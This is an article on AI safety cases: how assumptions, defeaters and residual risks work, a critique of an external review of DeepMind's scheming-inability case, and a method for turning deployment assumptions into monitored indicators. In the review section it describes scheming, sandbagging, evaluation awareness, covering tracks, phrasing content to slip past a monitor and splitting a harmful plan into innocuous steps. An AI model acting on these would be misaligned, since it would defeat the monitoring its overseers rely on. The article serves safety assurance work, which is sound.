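# Recasting deployment assumptions as monitored defeaters in AI safety cases

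## Safety cases, assumptions and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer writes it before a major decision, such as whether to start up a reactor or release a product. A reviewer then looks for flaws in it, and a board or a regulator decides. Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt the practice formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

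In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace the spread of safety cases to dissatisfaction with design rules. Developers in industries such as energy and transport used to assure safety by following these rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s suggested that they could do so without thinking through whether the whole system was safe. With a safety case, the reader presumes the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues want developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to write safety cases too. They concede that there is little data on whether the method makes systems safer. Practitioners mostly think well of it, while critics think it breeds false confidence.

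Much of the evidence for an AI model's safety comes from tests that the developer runs before release. Customers, attackers and the software around the model may all be different after release, so a reviewer can object that the test results may not apply (the scope challenge). The developer can respond with a narrower claim, that the model is safe under stated conditions. It then enforces and monitors those conditions, and promises to reopen the safety case when one of them fails. To judge this response, a reader needs to know how an unproved premise and an unanswered doubt each affect the argument.

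### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

In a widely used notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, a claim is a statement about the world that can be true or false, and evidence is data, such as a test result. An argument, in the notation's narrow sense, is the step that connects evidence to a claim, or several lower claims to a higher one. Together they form a tree with the top-level claim at its head.

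Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a hypothetical fragment that illustrates the parts of a safety case. Its top-level claim is that a developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI model offline. Three lower claims support it: monitoring detects every new attack type within a day, the developer revises the safety case in the time allotted, and the model goes offline within a day of the top-level claim becoming false. Even if all three hold, delays between the stages could push the total past seven days. The argument therefore needs a side-claim, an extra premise that the inference depends on, stating that each stage follows the last without delay.

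The lowest-level claims rest directly on evidence. For the claim about going offline, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency shutdown procedure. That inference also needs a side-claim that the test was representative of real conditions, which is hard to support.

### Assumptions, context and residual risks

An assumption is a statement that the argument takes as true without a supporting argument of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, the paper that introduced a stricter method of that name, note that people sometimes call any side-claim an assumption, even though a side-claim can be well supported by evidence. In a later report on the same method, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) use the term more narrowly, for a claim with nothing beneath it in the argument that the developer has marked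 as an assumption and justified in prose.

Context is the background that fixes what the claims are about. Buhl and colleagues' template separates context from assumptions under the heading of scope. In their example, the context is a system specification, which includes that anyone with a free online account can reach the model. The assumptions include an allowance for one year of expected gains from better prompting and better software around the model. Once the gains exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new safety case.

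A rough test is to ask what follows if the statement is wrong. If the context is wrong, the safety case describes a different system. If an assumption is wrong, the safety case describes the right system, but its conclusion may still fail. The test does not always give a clear answer. For example, the same sample specification includes an AI assistant that monitors users and flags suspected violations to staff. The assistant's existence is context, but the claim that it catches many violations is an assumption. A developer who labels the whole sentence as context accepts that assumption without supporting it.

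A residual risk is a doubt that the developer has left unresolved and explicitly accepted, whereas an assumption is a claim that the developer takes to be true. In the seven-day example, the developer might concede that monitoring will sometimes take longer than a day to notice an attack, and argue that the delay is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby's method covers residual doubts about gaps in the reasoning, about the evidence, and about steps that are valid on paper but unsound in the context of use. Barrett and colleagues tentatively add "contextual doubt", which concerns outside circumstances that the developer does not control. Doubts about who will use a model, and how good its attackers will become, are mostly of this kind. Barrett and colleagues also point out that the method requires the developer to assess the risk behind every doubt it accepts, but does not supply a way of doing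 so.

### Defeaters and where they come from

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, evidence or a step in the argument may fail. It has to be specific enough to investigate. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) found that several defeaters in the published literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives a reviewer nothing to investigate.

The idea of a defeater comes from philosophy. Stephen Toulmin argued in 1958 that in practical arguments people use a general rule to reach a conclusion from data, and that new information can always overturn the conclusion. Such reasoning is called defeasible. John Pollock later used the word "defeater" for information that obliges someone to withdraw a conclusion, and distinguished defeaters that attack the conclusion from those that attack the inference. Henry Prakken drew attention to attacks on the premises. In *Toward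 a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) applied all three kinds to safety work, using an argument adapted from Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen.

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. Harry has renounced British citizenship, so the conclusion is false.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the inference. Harry's parents were both foreigners with no legal settlement in Bermuda, so being born there does not settle the matter, though Harry may have become a citizen by some other route.
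- An undermining defeater discredits the evidence. Harry was born in London, so the premise is false, and the conclusion might still be true.

Whether a defeater is rebutting or undercutting depends on which claim it is assessed against. Barrett and colleagues challenge the shutdown test with a defeater citing evidence that staff will not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. They treat it as potentially rebutting the side-claim that the test was representative. The same doubt undercuts the claim that the model will go offline within a day, because the test succeeded but the claim does not follow from it.

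Disputes about deployment mostly involve undercutting defeaters. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) gives the example of a medical device's keypad. The evidence that its markings are unambiguous is a set of logs with no user errors. Someone can accept the logs and still doubt the conclusion, for example because the trial users or the conditions of use may have been atypical. The scope challenge likewise doesn't require questioning the evidence itself.

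Defeaters are usually divided into three kinds, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) used two, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) identifies seven broad categories.

Goodenough and his co-authors combined defeaters with Francis Bacon's much older idea of eliminative induction, in which confidence in a hypothesis grows as one rules out the reasons it might be false. If a reviewer has listed *n* doubts and the developer has eliminated *i* of them, confidence is "*i* out of *n*". This is not a probability, and it can't be compared between arguments. In their example, a single test of a small program removes three doubts out of four if one counts blocks of code, and one out of two if one counts paths through the program. Either way one doubt is left, and that is what a reviewer should care about. The approach grew into eliminative argumentation,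 in which one starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason for believing it. In Assurance 2.0, the preferred argument is a positive one for safety, and defeaters serve mainly to challenge it.

### How Assurance 2.0 assesses them

Assurance 2.0 is not an industry standard. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, at most two of whom named it as a way of gaining confidence in a safety case. However, it has been used in frontier AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a team of six spent about three months, part-time, applying it to a Google DeepMind safety case. It is useful here because its rules for assumptions and doubts are explicit enough to work through by hand.

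The rules, as Bloomfield and colleagues set them out, allow three values: true, false and unsupported. A higher claim is true only if every lower claim and side-claim under it is true. Otherwise it is unsupported, and so is everything above it, up to the top-level claim. (The rules for ordinary defeaters never make the claim above false, because a broken argument for safety is no proof of danger.)

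| Element | Its own value | Effect on the claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Assumption, marked and justified | True | Can be true |
| Open defeater | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Sustained defeater | True | Unsupported until the developer makes changes |
| Refuted defeater | False | Unaffected |
| Defeater accepted as a residual risk | Counted as false | Unaffected |

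A defeater is open when nobody has investigated it, or when the investigation has settled nothing. To refute it, the developer argues that it is false, and can keep the exchange on file for later reviewers with the same worry. A defeater is sustained when the argument for it holds up, in which case the safety case, and perhaps the system, has to change. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a newly installed electric light. The case for it is that the bulb, switch and wiring are all in order. A reviewer objects that they are in order now but may soon fail. The objection is fair, so the claim needs rewriting to cover a specified period and pattern of use.

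The remaining option is for the developer to accept the defeater as a residual risk and justify in writing why the risk is tolerable, given its likelihood and impact. In the bookkeeping, an accepted defeater then has the same effect as a disproved one, so a reviewer can tell them apart only by reading the justifications.

Everything that follows depends on the difference between an assumption and an open defeater. Neither has a finished argument beneath it, but an assumption counts as true once justified and can support the top-level claim, while an open defeater leaves the claim above it unsupported. For example, if "the test was representative of real conditions" is entered as an assumption, the case can close. If a reviewer instead enters "the test may not have been representative" as a defeater, the case stays open until somebody deals with it, even though the same is known about the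 test in both versions.

The software that applies these rules evaluates only the logic, so people have to judge whether an assumption is well justified. As a safeguard, anyone who finds the justification inadequate can attach a defeater to the assumption, which is then no longer treated as true. But this only works if someone thinks to do it, because assumptions are treated as true by default.

A claim can be judged "true" without being certain, and the method calculates confidence separately, using the sum of doubts. This adds up the doubt in each lower claim and side-claim to give a cautious estimate of the doubt in the claim above. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fragment with seven components and found that each needed about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute numbers and use them for comparison. Even so, the arithmetic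 is a reason to be wary of a long list of assumptions that each look fairly safe.

### The running example

The following case is invented. A developer has built a model with strong hacking ability, useful to people who defend computer networks and dangerous in other hands. It wants to offer the model through an online service to vetted organisations. Before launch, testers tried to get past the safeguards that block harmful requests, and did not manage to extract serious help with an attack. The top-level claim is that offering the model in this way does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The step from the tests to that claim relies on four deployment conditions, facts that must hold once the service is running:

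1. Only verified organisations use the model.
2. Customers cannot fine-tune it (train it further on data of their own) or obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
3. It has only the tools it was tested with.
4. Attackers are no better at evading its safeguards than the testers were.

Each of these assumptions can fail. If a verified customer resells its account, the users are no longer the ones the developer had in mind, as with the atypical users of the keypad. If a customer manages to fine-tune the model, the test results are for a different model from the one that customer is now using, which Goodenough and colleagues would class as an undermining defeater. A new tool, such as one that lets the model run code on outside machines, might turn harmless advice into a working attack. And if attackers find a trick that the testers never tried, the test report is still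 accurate but no longer supports the conclusion drawn from it.

Suppose the developer enters all four as assumptions and gives a sensible justification for each. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules they count as true, and so does the top-level claim if the rest of the argument holds. Under the sum of doubts, 95% confidence in each condition would leave only 80% confidence in the claim, even with no doubt anywhere else. If a reviewer then attaches a single open defeater to the fourth condition, that attackers may have improved since the tests, the top-level claim becomes unsupported. The developer can try to refute the defeater, which is difficult when it concerns people who have not attacked yet, or accept it as a residual risk. It can also rewrite the assumption as a defeater that someone keeps checking after launch. This departs from Assurance 2.0 as Bloomfield and colleagues describe it, since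 they expect defeaters to be short-lived and mostly gone by the time a case closes.

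## How reviewers challenge the step from testing to deployment

An argument from test results to safety in deployment usually has this form:

1. The system behaved safely in tests.
2. Deployment resembles the tests in the respects that matter.
3. So the system will behave safely in deployment.

A reviewer who raises the scope challenge questions the claim that test conditions resemble deployment, which developers can easily leave unstated. Gohar and Hunter give two examples involving drones. In one, someone concludes that a drone has enough power for an eight-minute flight because its battery lasted through two one-minute flights. In the other, engineers work out the highest safe wind speed from tests that did not include turbulent wind. In both cases, the measurements may be accurate, but they don't support the conclusion.

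Deployment always differs from a test in some way, and most of the differences are harmless. A useful challenge therefore identifies a difference and explains how it could change the result, and the developer then has to respond.

### How deployment can differ from the tests

The claim that testing resembles deployment is often easier to defend in older industries. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, engineers in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power build to a precise specification, and the same inputs produce the same outputs, so a safety argument stays fairly stable until the design changes. AI developers, by contrast, discover what a model can do after training it, and its risks change with the prompts, fine-tuning and surrounding software.

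One difference between testing and deployment is that some users will be more persistent than testers, who have limited time. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a policy for severe risks, Google accepts that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing the risk. It concludes that its tests need to be conservative, and it tries to give the model suitable software and computing power during them.

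The number of attackers matters too, even if none of them is more skilled than the testers. Suppose the testers in the running example made 1,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, and all failed. If the true success rate is one in a thousand, the testers had a 37% chance of seeing no successes. Attackers who make 100,000 attempts at that rate will succeed about 100 times. Google likewise notes that a small private deployment may be much less risky than a large public one.

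Tools and accumulated context can also change what a model does. The journalist Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a November 2026 Anthropic paper had criticised single-prompt tests. A model may refuse a harmful request at first and then comply after the user gradually changes the context or rephrases the request several times. New tools add to the danger, as in the running example.

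A model may also change after the tests. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when this happens, and Lee and colleagues point out that updates can arrive without notice.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. It might even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety documents for Google's newest model, the blogger thezvi notes that the model is much more aware of being evaluated than its predecessors, though it is unclear how much this affects the results.

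### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, contains a detailed challenge to the scope of a real safety case. In that case, made in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's intentions.

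According to the reviewers, DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: situational awareness, which is roughly the ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment, and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans. DeepMind also argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because the model did badly on tasks designed to stand in for real scheming.

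The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the review and had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified the top-level claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. The group then checked its scope and logic, built a model of the deployed system, mapped routes to severe harm, and weighed the test evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

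The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's confirmation bias. Many of the doubts they later developed had come up in the first reading, so a reviewer with much less time might still find a good share of them. Robin Bloomfield, who co-created Assurance 2.0, helped design the review, so it demonstrates the method but does not test it independently.

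### What the safety case left undefined

The top-level claim was that a given model, in a given deployment, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. DeepMind described the deployment as internal, but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. If it meant all of Google, the model might be working on Search, Android or Google Cloud, where a mistake could affect billions of people. DeepMind also did not explain in detail which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or who would oversee it. Oversight matters a great deal because the argument assumed that people would watch the model at least as closely as they watch human employees.

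DeepMind did not define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers also found that the safety case did not justify how long its conclusion would remain valid. DeepMind extended the conclusion to "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie this limit to anything measurable. Meanwhile, it was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the safety case relied on. Planning, creativity and an understanding of what people are thinking make a model more useful, but also help it conceal things.

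Later events suggest that this worry was reasonable. In October 2026, Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. According to the executive summary, as quoted by thezvi, Google could not rule out that the model, without added safeguards, was approaching the level of stealth and situational awareness at which the company starts to treat misalignment as a significant risk. An argument from inability can therefore go out of date within a year and a half. This does not show that DeepMind was wrong about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Argon came far too late to count as its immediate successor.

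Google now uses the same kind of argument in its policy framework. It deems a model's risk acceptable if assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the listed capability levels, reasoning that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. If the tests miss an ability that appears in deployment, Google may release the model without the safeguards it would otherwise have required.

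### Testing a model and deploying a system

DeepMind mainly tested the model in isolation. A company that deploys a model surrounds it with other software and people, and the reviewers argued that the safety case should be about that whole system. DeepMind had not published a description of such a system, so the reviewers drew up their own, with eleven components in four layers.

| Layer | Components | What it could add in deployment |
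|---|---|---|
| Human governance | The person who sets tasks; the person who reviews and approves the work | Reviewers who are rushed, tired or too trusting |
| Orchestration | Software that runs the model as an agent; assembly of prompts and context; memory | Knowledge built up over many sessions; long chains of actions |
| Inference | The model itself | The abilities that DeepMind's tests were meant to measure |
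| Control and execution | Access rules; the gateway to tools; safety monitors; logs; incident response | The power to act on real systems; monitors with blind spots |

The extra components matter because they can partly supply the two abilities that the model is supposed to lack. A model that is poor at working out its situation may not need to do so if its prompt describes the setting and its memory keeps what it learned in earlier sessions. An agent might also evade the monitors without being especially stealthy, by carrying out a harmful plan as a series of file reads, configuration changes and requests to other software, none of which looks suspicious by itself. The reviewers did not build or test such a system, so their argument does not establish how much ability the surrounding software would add.

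The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. DeepMind had relied on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In reply, the reviewers cited two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes.

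CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both cases count against the claim as DeepMind worded it. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because nobody at either company was trying to do damage or hide it.

### Why the evidence was moderate for the tests and weak for deployment

For each claim, two of the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and that current models did not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour those tasks measured. They found only weak support for the claims that mattered to the safety case, which were that the model lacked the stealth and the situational awareness relevant to deployment.

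Repeated failure on DeepMind's tasks supports the narrow claim about situational awareness, because if that claim were false, models would reliably show the behaviour on these tasks. The same failures are little evidence for the broader claim, which could be false because the model has the ability only when it has memory, a detailed prompt or several sessions to work with. Such a model would still fail the tasks.

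The reviewers gave no numbers because they thought any figures would be too subjective, but invented ones make the point clearer. Suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 90% of the time, and a model whose ability shows up in the tests fails 10% of the time. Failure is then nine times as likely if the ability is absent. But a model whose ability appears only in deployment might fail 80% of the time. Someone who initially gave absence and this last possibility a 50% chance each would be only 53% confident of absence after seeing the model fail.

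The reviewers also counted about three distinct tests among DeepMind's eleven for situational awareness, because nine of them required the model to notice that it could not finish a job without changing a configuration file. Most of the eleven ran for a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds over time. A model could also fail because it gave up too easily or used its tools badly, which would show nothing about its awareness.

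The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests provided most of the evidence. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to word prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. A third test, of long-term strategic rule-breaking, was harder to interpret because a model that planned poorly would fail it too. In a fourth, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. That hardly suggests inability, but the reviewers regarded the test as more about persuasion than stealth.

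Even the narrow claims lacked strong support. The human scores used for comparison were few and noisy, at least one pass mark was arbitrary, and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. DeepMind had been open about much of this, and the reviewers credit it with having already noted ten of the twenty defeaters they list.

### Validity boundaries and triggers for re-evaluation

The reviewers want a developer to say in advance when its safety case stops applying, by setting explicit validity boundaries in terms of the model version, the deployment context and measurable capability thresholds. They also want the safety case to list the events that call for a re-evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in capability found through continuous evaluation, a change in the scope of deployment, or new intelligence about threats. To notice such events, the developer needs a process for collecting data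 on incidents, near misses and odd behaviour, and for using it to update its risk assessment. The reviewers warn that without this process, even a well-built safety case "degrades silently".

If the developer is working to improve an ability that the safety case says is absent, reviewers want the developer to explain why the conclusion should still hold for the stated period and what evidence would overturn it.

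Reviewers need a description of the deployment to do any of this. They ask for the user groups, permitted tasks, degree of autonomy, tools and network access, and oversight arrangements. Where the argument relies on a safeguard, they want evidence that the developer applied it in the setting the case covers. Ideally, trusted reviewers could also run tests themselves and see how the results change under different prompts or deployment conditions.

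These proposals are a good but general checklist. The reviewers do not say how large a jump in capability should count, or who at the company should act when it happens.

### How far the review's criticism goes

Google cited the safety case in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the reviewers could not establish whether it informed the decision to deploy the model or was only exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, the missing details about users and oversight are a smaller fault, but the weak link between the tests and deployment would still be a fault.

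The reviewers worked from public documents, so DeepMind may have had internal material that would have answered some of their objections. They also completed only one round of criticism, whereas a fuller process would have let DeepMind respond and revise. DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply.

The reviewers argue only that the evidence did not justify the claim, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme or that deploying it would cause severe harm. They also describe the gaps as typical of the field and praise DeepMind for being unusually explicit about its reasoning.

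### Four replies to a scope challenge

Suppose the developer in the running example wants to let customers connect its model to a tool that runs code on outside machines. A reviewer objects that nobody has tested the model with this tool. The developer can reply in four ways, and may need more than one.

The developer can look for better evidence by repeating the tests with the tool connected. The reviewers similarly suggested that DeepMind test the whole deployed agent, with memory and over several sessions. If the new tests are realistic, they answer the objection. However, some differences are hard to test, such as how skilled next year's attackers will be. Testing can also rarely support a very strong claim. The reviewers note that where severe harm is possible, industries often want failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would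 take about three billion trials without a failure, even if every trial were perfectly realistic.

The developer could also change the system, for example by running the code in a sealed environment that cannot reach outside machines. This would remove the difference that worried the reviewer, but the new safeguard would need its own evidence, including evidence that it works under deployment conditions.

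The developer can instead narrow the claim to customers who do not have the tool. The existing tests may then be enough, but only while those customers lack the tool, so the developer has to block it and keep checking that the block works. The reviewers recommended a version of this to DeepMind, in response to the worry that commercial pressure would weaken its oversight. They suggested limiting the claim to a specific environment with specific oversight mechanisms and treating the safety case as inapplicable wherever those mechanisms are missing.

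Or it can connect the tool and accept the doubt as a residual risk, with a written justification. The reviewers assumed that DeepMind had done this with the defeaters it acknowledged, since it maintained that the safety case would hold in the near future. But they found no estimate of the risks and no explanation of why the risks were acceptable.

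## Turning an assumption into a monitored defeater

If a developer's safety claim covers only customers who don't have a risky tool, the developer has to make sure those customers don't get it later. The safety case should therefore state what the developer will check after launch and what it will do if a check fails. Buhl and colleagues, who argued for safety cases in 2024, listed when and how to update one after deployment among the questions that still needed research.

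One approach is to rewrite the assumption as a monitored defeater, which is a statement that the condition has failed, together with a measurement that would reveal the failure and a planned response. "Monitored defeater" is not a standard term, but engineers in other fields have similar methods. The closest is in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023). They go through a finished safety case piece by piece, asking what could defeat each piece in operation. For each answer they specify what to monitor and what reading would count as evidence against the safety case. They illustrate the method with a simplified self-driving car but do not test it in operation.

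### The procedure

In the running example, the easiest condition to rewrite is that the model has only the tools it was tested with. The developer would rewrite it in six steps.

1. Find the assumption that carries the inference. The developer looks for an unproved statement whose failure would leave the test results accurate but the conclusion unsupported. Here, it is that the deployed model has no tools beyond those in the tests.
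2. Make the claim conditional on it. The claim becomes that offering the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattack while the service connects it only to tools on the tested list.
3. Add a separate claim that the condition holds and that the developer will maintain it. The evidence might include the list of tools at launch and a test of the controls that stop staff from adding others. Without this claim, the safety case is about a hypothetical deployment.
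4. Write the defeater: "The service has connected the model to a tool that is not on the tested list." This describes the failure of the condition, not the attack that might follow, so the developer has a chance to act before any harm occurs.
5. Attach an indicator, a threshold, a responsible person, a fallback action and a deadline. For example, software might compare the connected tools with the tested list every ten minutes. A single mismatch would oblige a named engineer to disconnect the tool within five minutes.
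6. Decide in advance what status the claim will have if the indicator fires, and what status it will have if the monitoring stops.

Some developers have not completed the first step, which is to state their assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, scored one company at 50% for outlining its assumptions. The company acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but left the details to other documents. The review suggests assumptions that a policy relying on automated monitoring might need to state, such as that the model's written reasoning is faithful and that the model does not collude with its monitor.

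The threshold in step 5 can be set to trigger before the system becomes unsafe. In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example, a car missed far fewer pedestrians in tests than its safety requirement allowed. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy set the trigger at 10% above the miss rate in the tests, still within the requirement. The operator would then learn that the tests no longer predicted the car's performance while the car was still acceptably safe.

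### Koopman's safety performance indicators

Step 5 borrows heavily from the safety performance indicator, a concept in UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, a blog post by Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane (2021), defines an indicator as a measured quantity and a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false.

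Much of what companies measure is therefore not a safety performance indicator. How smoothly a car takes corners matters to passengers, but it is not a safety performance indicator unless a claim in the safety case depends on it. One camera's 1% miss rate is not an indicator on its own either, because whether that rate is good enough depends on the car's other sensors. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes using these indicators to assess whether the assumptions underlying a safety case hold, which is their role here.

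Some violations are visible only in data from a whole fleet. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be within that limit, so the developer has to check the records of all its vehicles to see whether the rate is too high. Likewise, an AI developer might learn much more from seeing the same odd request across fifty accounts than from seeing it in one.

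The definition is also asymmetric. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out that a claim can be false even when its indicator shows no violation. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by looking for losses that occurred without an earlier violation of a lower-level indicator.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds a third component, exposure, which is the period or number of occasions over which the measurement runs. Without it, two failures in ten attempts would look the same as two in ten thousand. The paper's main concern is practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance, and nobody notices the rising risk because nothing has gone wrong yet.

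Denney and Pai illustrate this with invented figures for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A backup is supposed to disengage the aircraft's AI vision system when it goes wrong. The backup worked in 24 of 32 tests, and the indicator allows at most two failures in ten taxi operations. The operators then let the aircraft stray further before the backup steps in, to free the runway sooner. By the original definition of failure, the backup now fails four times in ten. When Denney and Pai update their estimates with these results, the probability of the aircraft running off the side of the runway rises about 1.49-fold, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The official risk category is still "low". When the operators also relax the emergency braking, the probability reaches about 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original figure and over the agreed limit. All of this can happen without any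 aircraft leaving the runway.

Someone who watched only the risk category would have missed the first change. The indicator showed it because Denney and Pai kept counting failures by the original definition after the operators relaxed the rule. Likewise, in the running example, if the developer loosens its definition of a "verified organisation" to sign up more customers, it should keep counting the customers who would have failed the old definition.

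The first change also shows that a violation doesn't necessarily make the whole system unacceptable. Denney and Pai think the relaxed backup may still be safe enough. The claim about the backup has failed, so the developer has to work out how that affects the claims above it.

### Leveson's assumption-based indicators

Koopman and Kane's definition covers measurement but leaves open how a developer should prepare for a violation. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, deals with this at length. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015), she argues that the best warning signs come from the assumptions behind a system's design, and adapts a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption has broken or become dangerously weak, and distinguishes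 four other elements:

- Shaping actions maintain an assumption. In the running example, the developer could build the service without any function for fine-tuning.
- Hedging actions prepare for an assumption to fail. The developer could write and rehearse a procedure for suspending a customer.
- Signposts are foreseeable points at which the controls may have to change, such as the launch of a new tool, with the response planned in advance.
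- Assumption checking happens during operation. Staff ask whether the assumptions still hold, which can reveal changes that nobody planned.

In the procedure above, shaping actions support the claim that the developer will maintain the condition, and hedging actions make the fallback possible. The developer uses signposts and assumption checking to decide when to re-examine the assumption.

Leveson wants each indicator to be listed with the assumption it concerns, how and when someone will check it, and what action follows if the assumption has failed. She also wants developers to write the action plans before anything goes wrong, because people tend to explain away bad news that conflicts with their other goals. For the same reason, she suggests that an independent group may need to monitor the indicators and act on them, instead of managers with deadlines.

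One of her examples, the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, shows why a named person is needed. The designers of the aircraft's collision-avoidance system assumed that airlines would train pilots to follow it whenever it conflicted with an air traffic controller. One of the airlines had not done so for a long time. Apparently, either nobody had the job of checking, or whoever had it was not doing it.

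Leveson decides which assumptions need an indicator by asking whether they could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not by estimating how likely they are to fail. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Boeing's 787 had two battery failures in its first 52,000 flight hours, against an assumed rate of one in ten million. The drawback is that a great many assumptions could plausibly fail. Before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month, and none of them helped to predict the accident. Leveson replies that shaping and hedging actions can deal with most assumptions, which then need only an occasional check that the actions still work.

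Some evidence suggests that a structured search finds useful indicators. Researchers who applied a related method at a drinking-water plant found 43 warning signs, and the operators were already using only six of them. The plant adopted 14 of the signs, but Leveson does not report whether this made it safer.

### When the indicator fires or the monitoring stops

A monitored defeater fits well into the category that Bloomfield and colleagues call an exact defeater, which is the precise negation of the claim it attacks. For example, "The service has connected the model to an untested tool" is an exact defeater of the claim that it has not. The following results come from their rules plus one added here, that evidence past its expiry date counts as missing.

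| Situation | Defeater | Claim that the condition holds | Top-level claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is current and within the threshold | False | True | True, if the rest of the argument holds |
| Indicator has fired, cause unknown | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Developer has confirmed the failure | True | False | Unsupported |
| Monitoring has stopped and the evidence has expired | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

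The top-level claim is unsupported in the last three situations, but the developer has different work to do in each. After a confirmed failure, it must repair the system or narrow the claim. If the monitoring has stopped, it must restore the measurements. The fallback action should begin in all three situations. A developer that waits for proof of failure could leave a dangerous service running because its logs were down.

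Koopman and Kane would treat the claim as false as soon as the indicator fires. This makes sense for a direct measurement, such as a comparison of two lists of tools. But it is too quick for an unusual login, which might come from a stolen account or an employee on holiday.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow for this kind of doubt. Once a trigger has fired, the operator of a self-driving car works out which parts of the safety case it affects, then either rebuts the counter-evidence in writing or acts on it. The operator might argue that the car's other sensors made up for the shortfall, or that the conditions were very unusual and unlikely to recur. If there is no good rebuttal, the operator restricts the car, for example by lowering its speed, and states the restriction at the top of the safety case until the problem is fixed. For a model that can help with cyberattacks, restricting first and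 writing the rebuttal afterwards would be safer.

A three-valued scheme cannot express gradual loss of confidence. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use numbers instead, and try them out on software that detects traffic cones in a simulator. They divide an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* good observations and *s* bad ones, a standard version of the formula gives:

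- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

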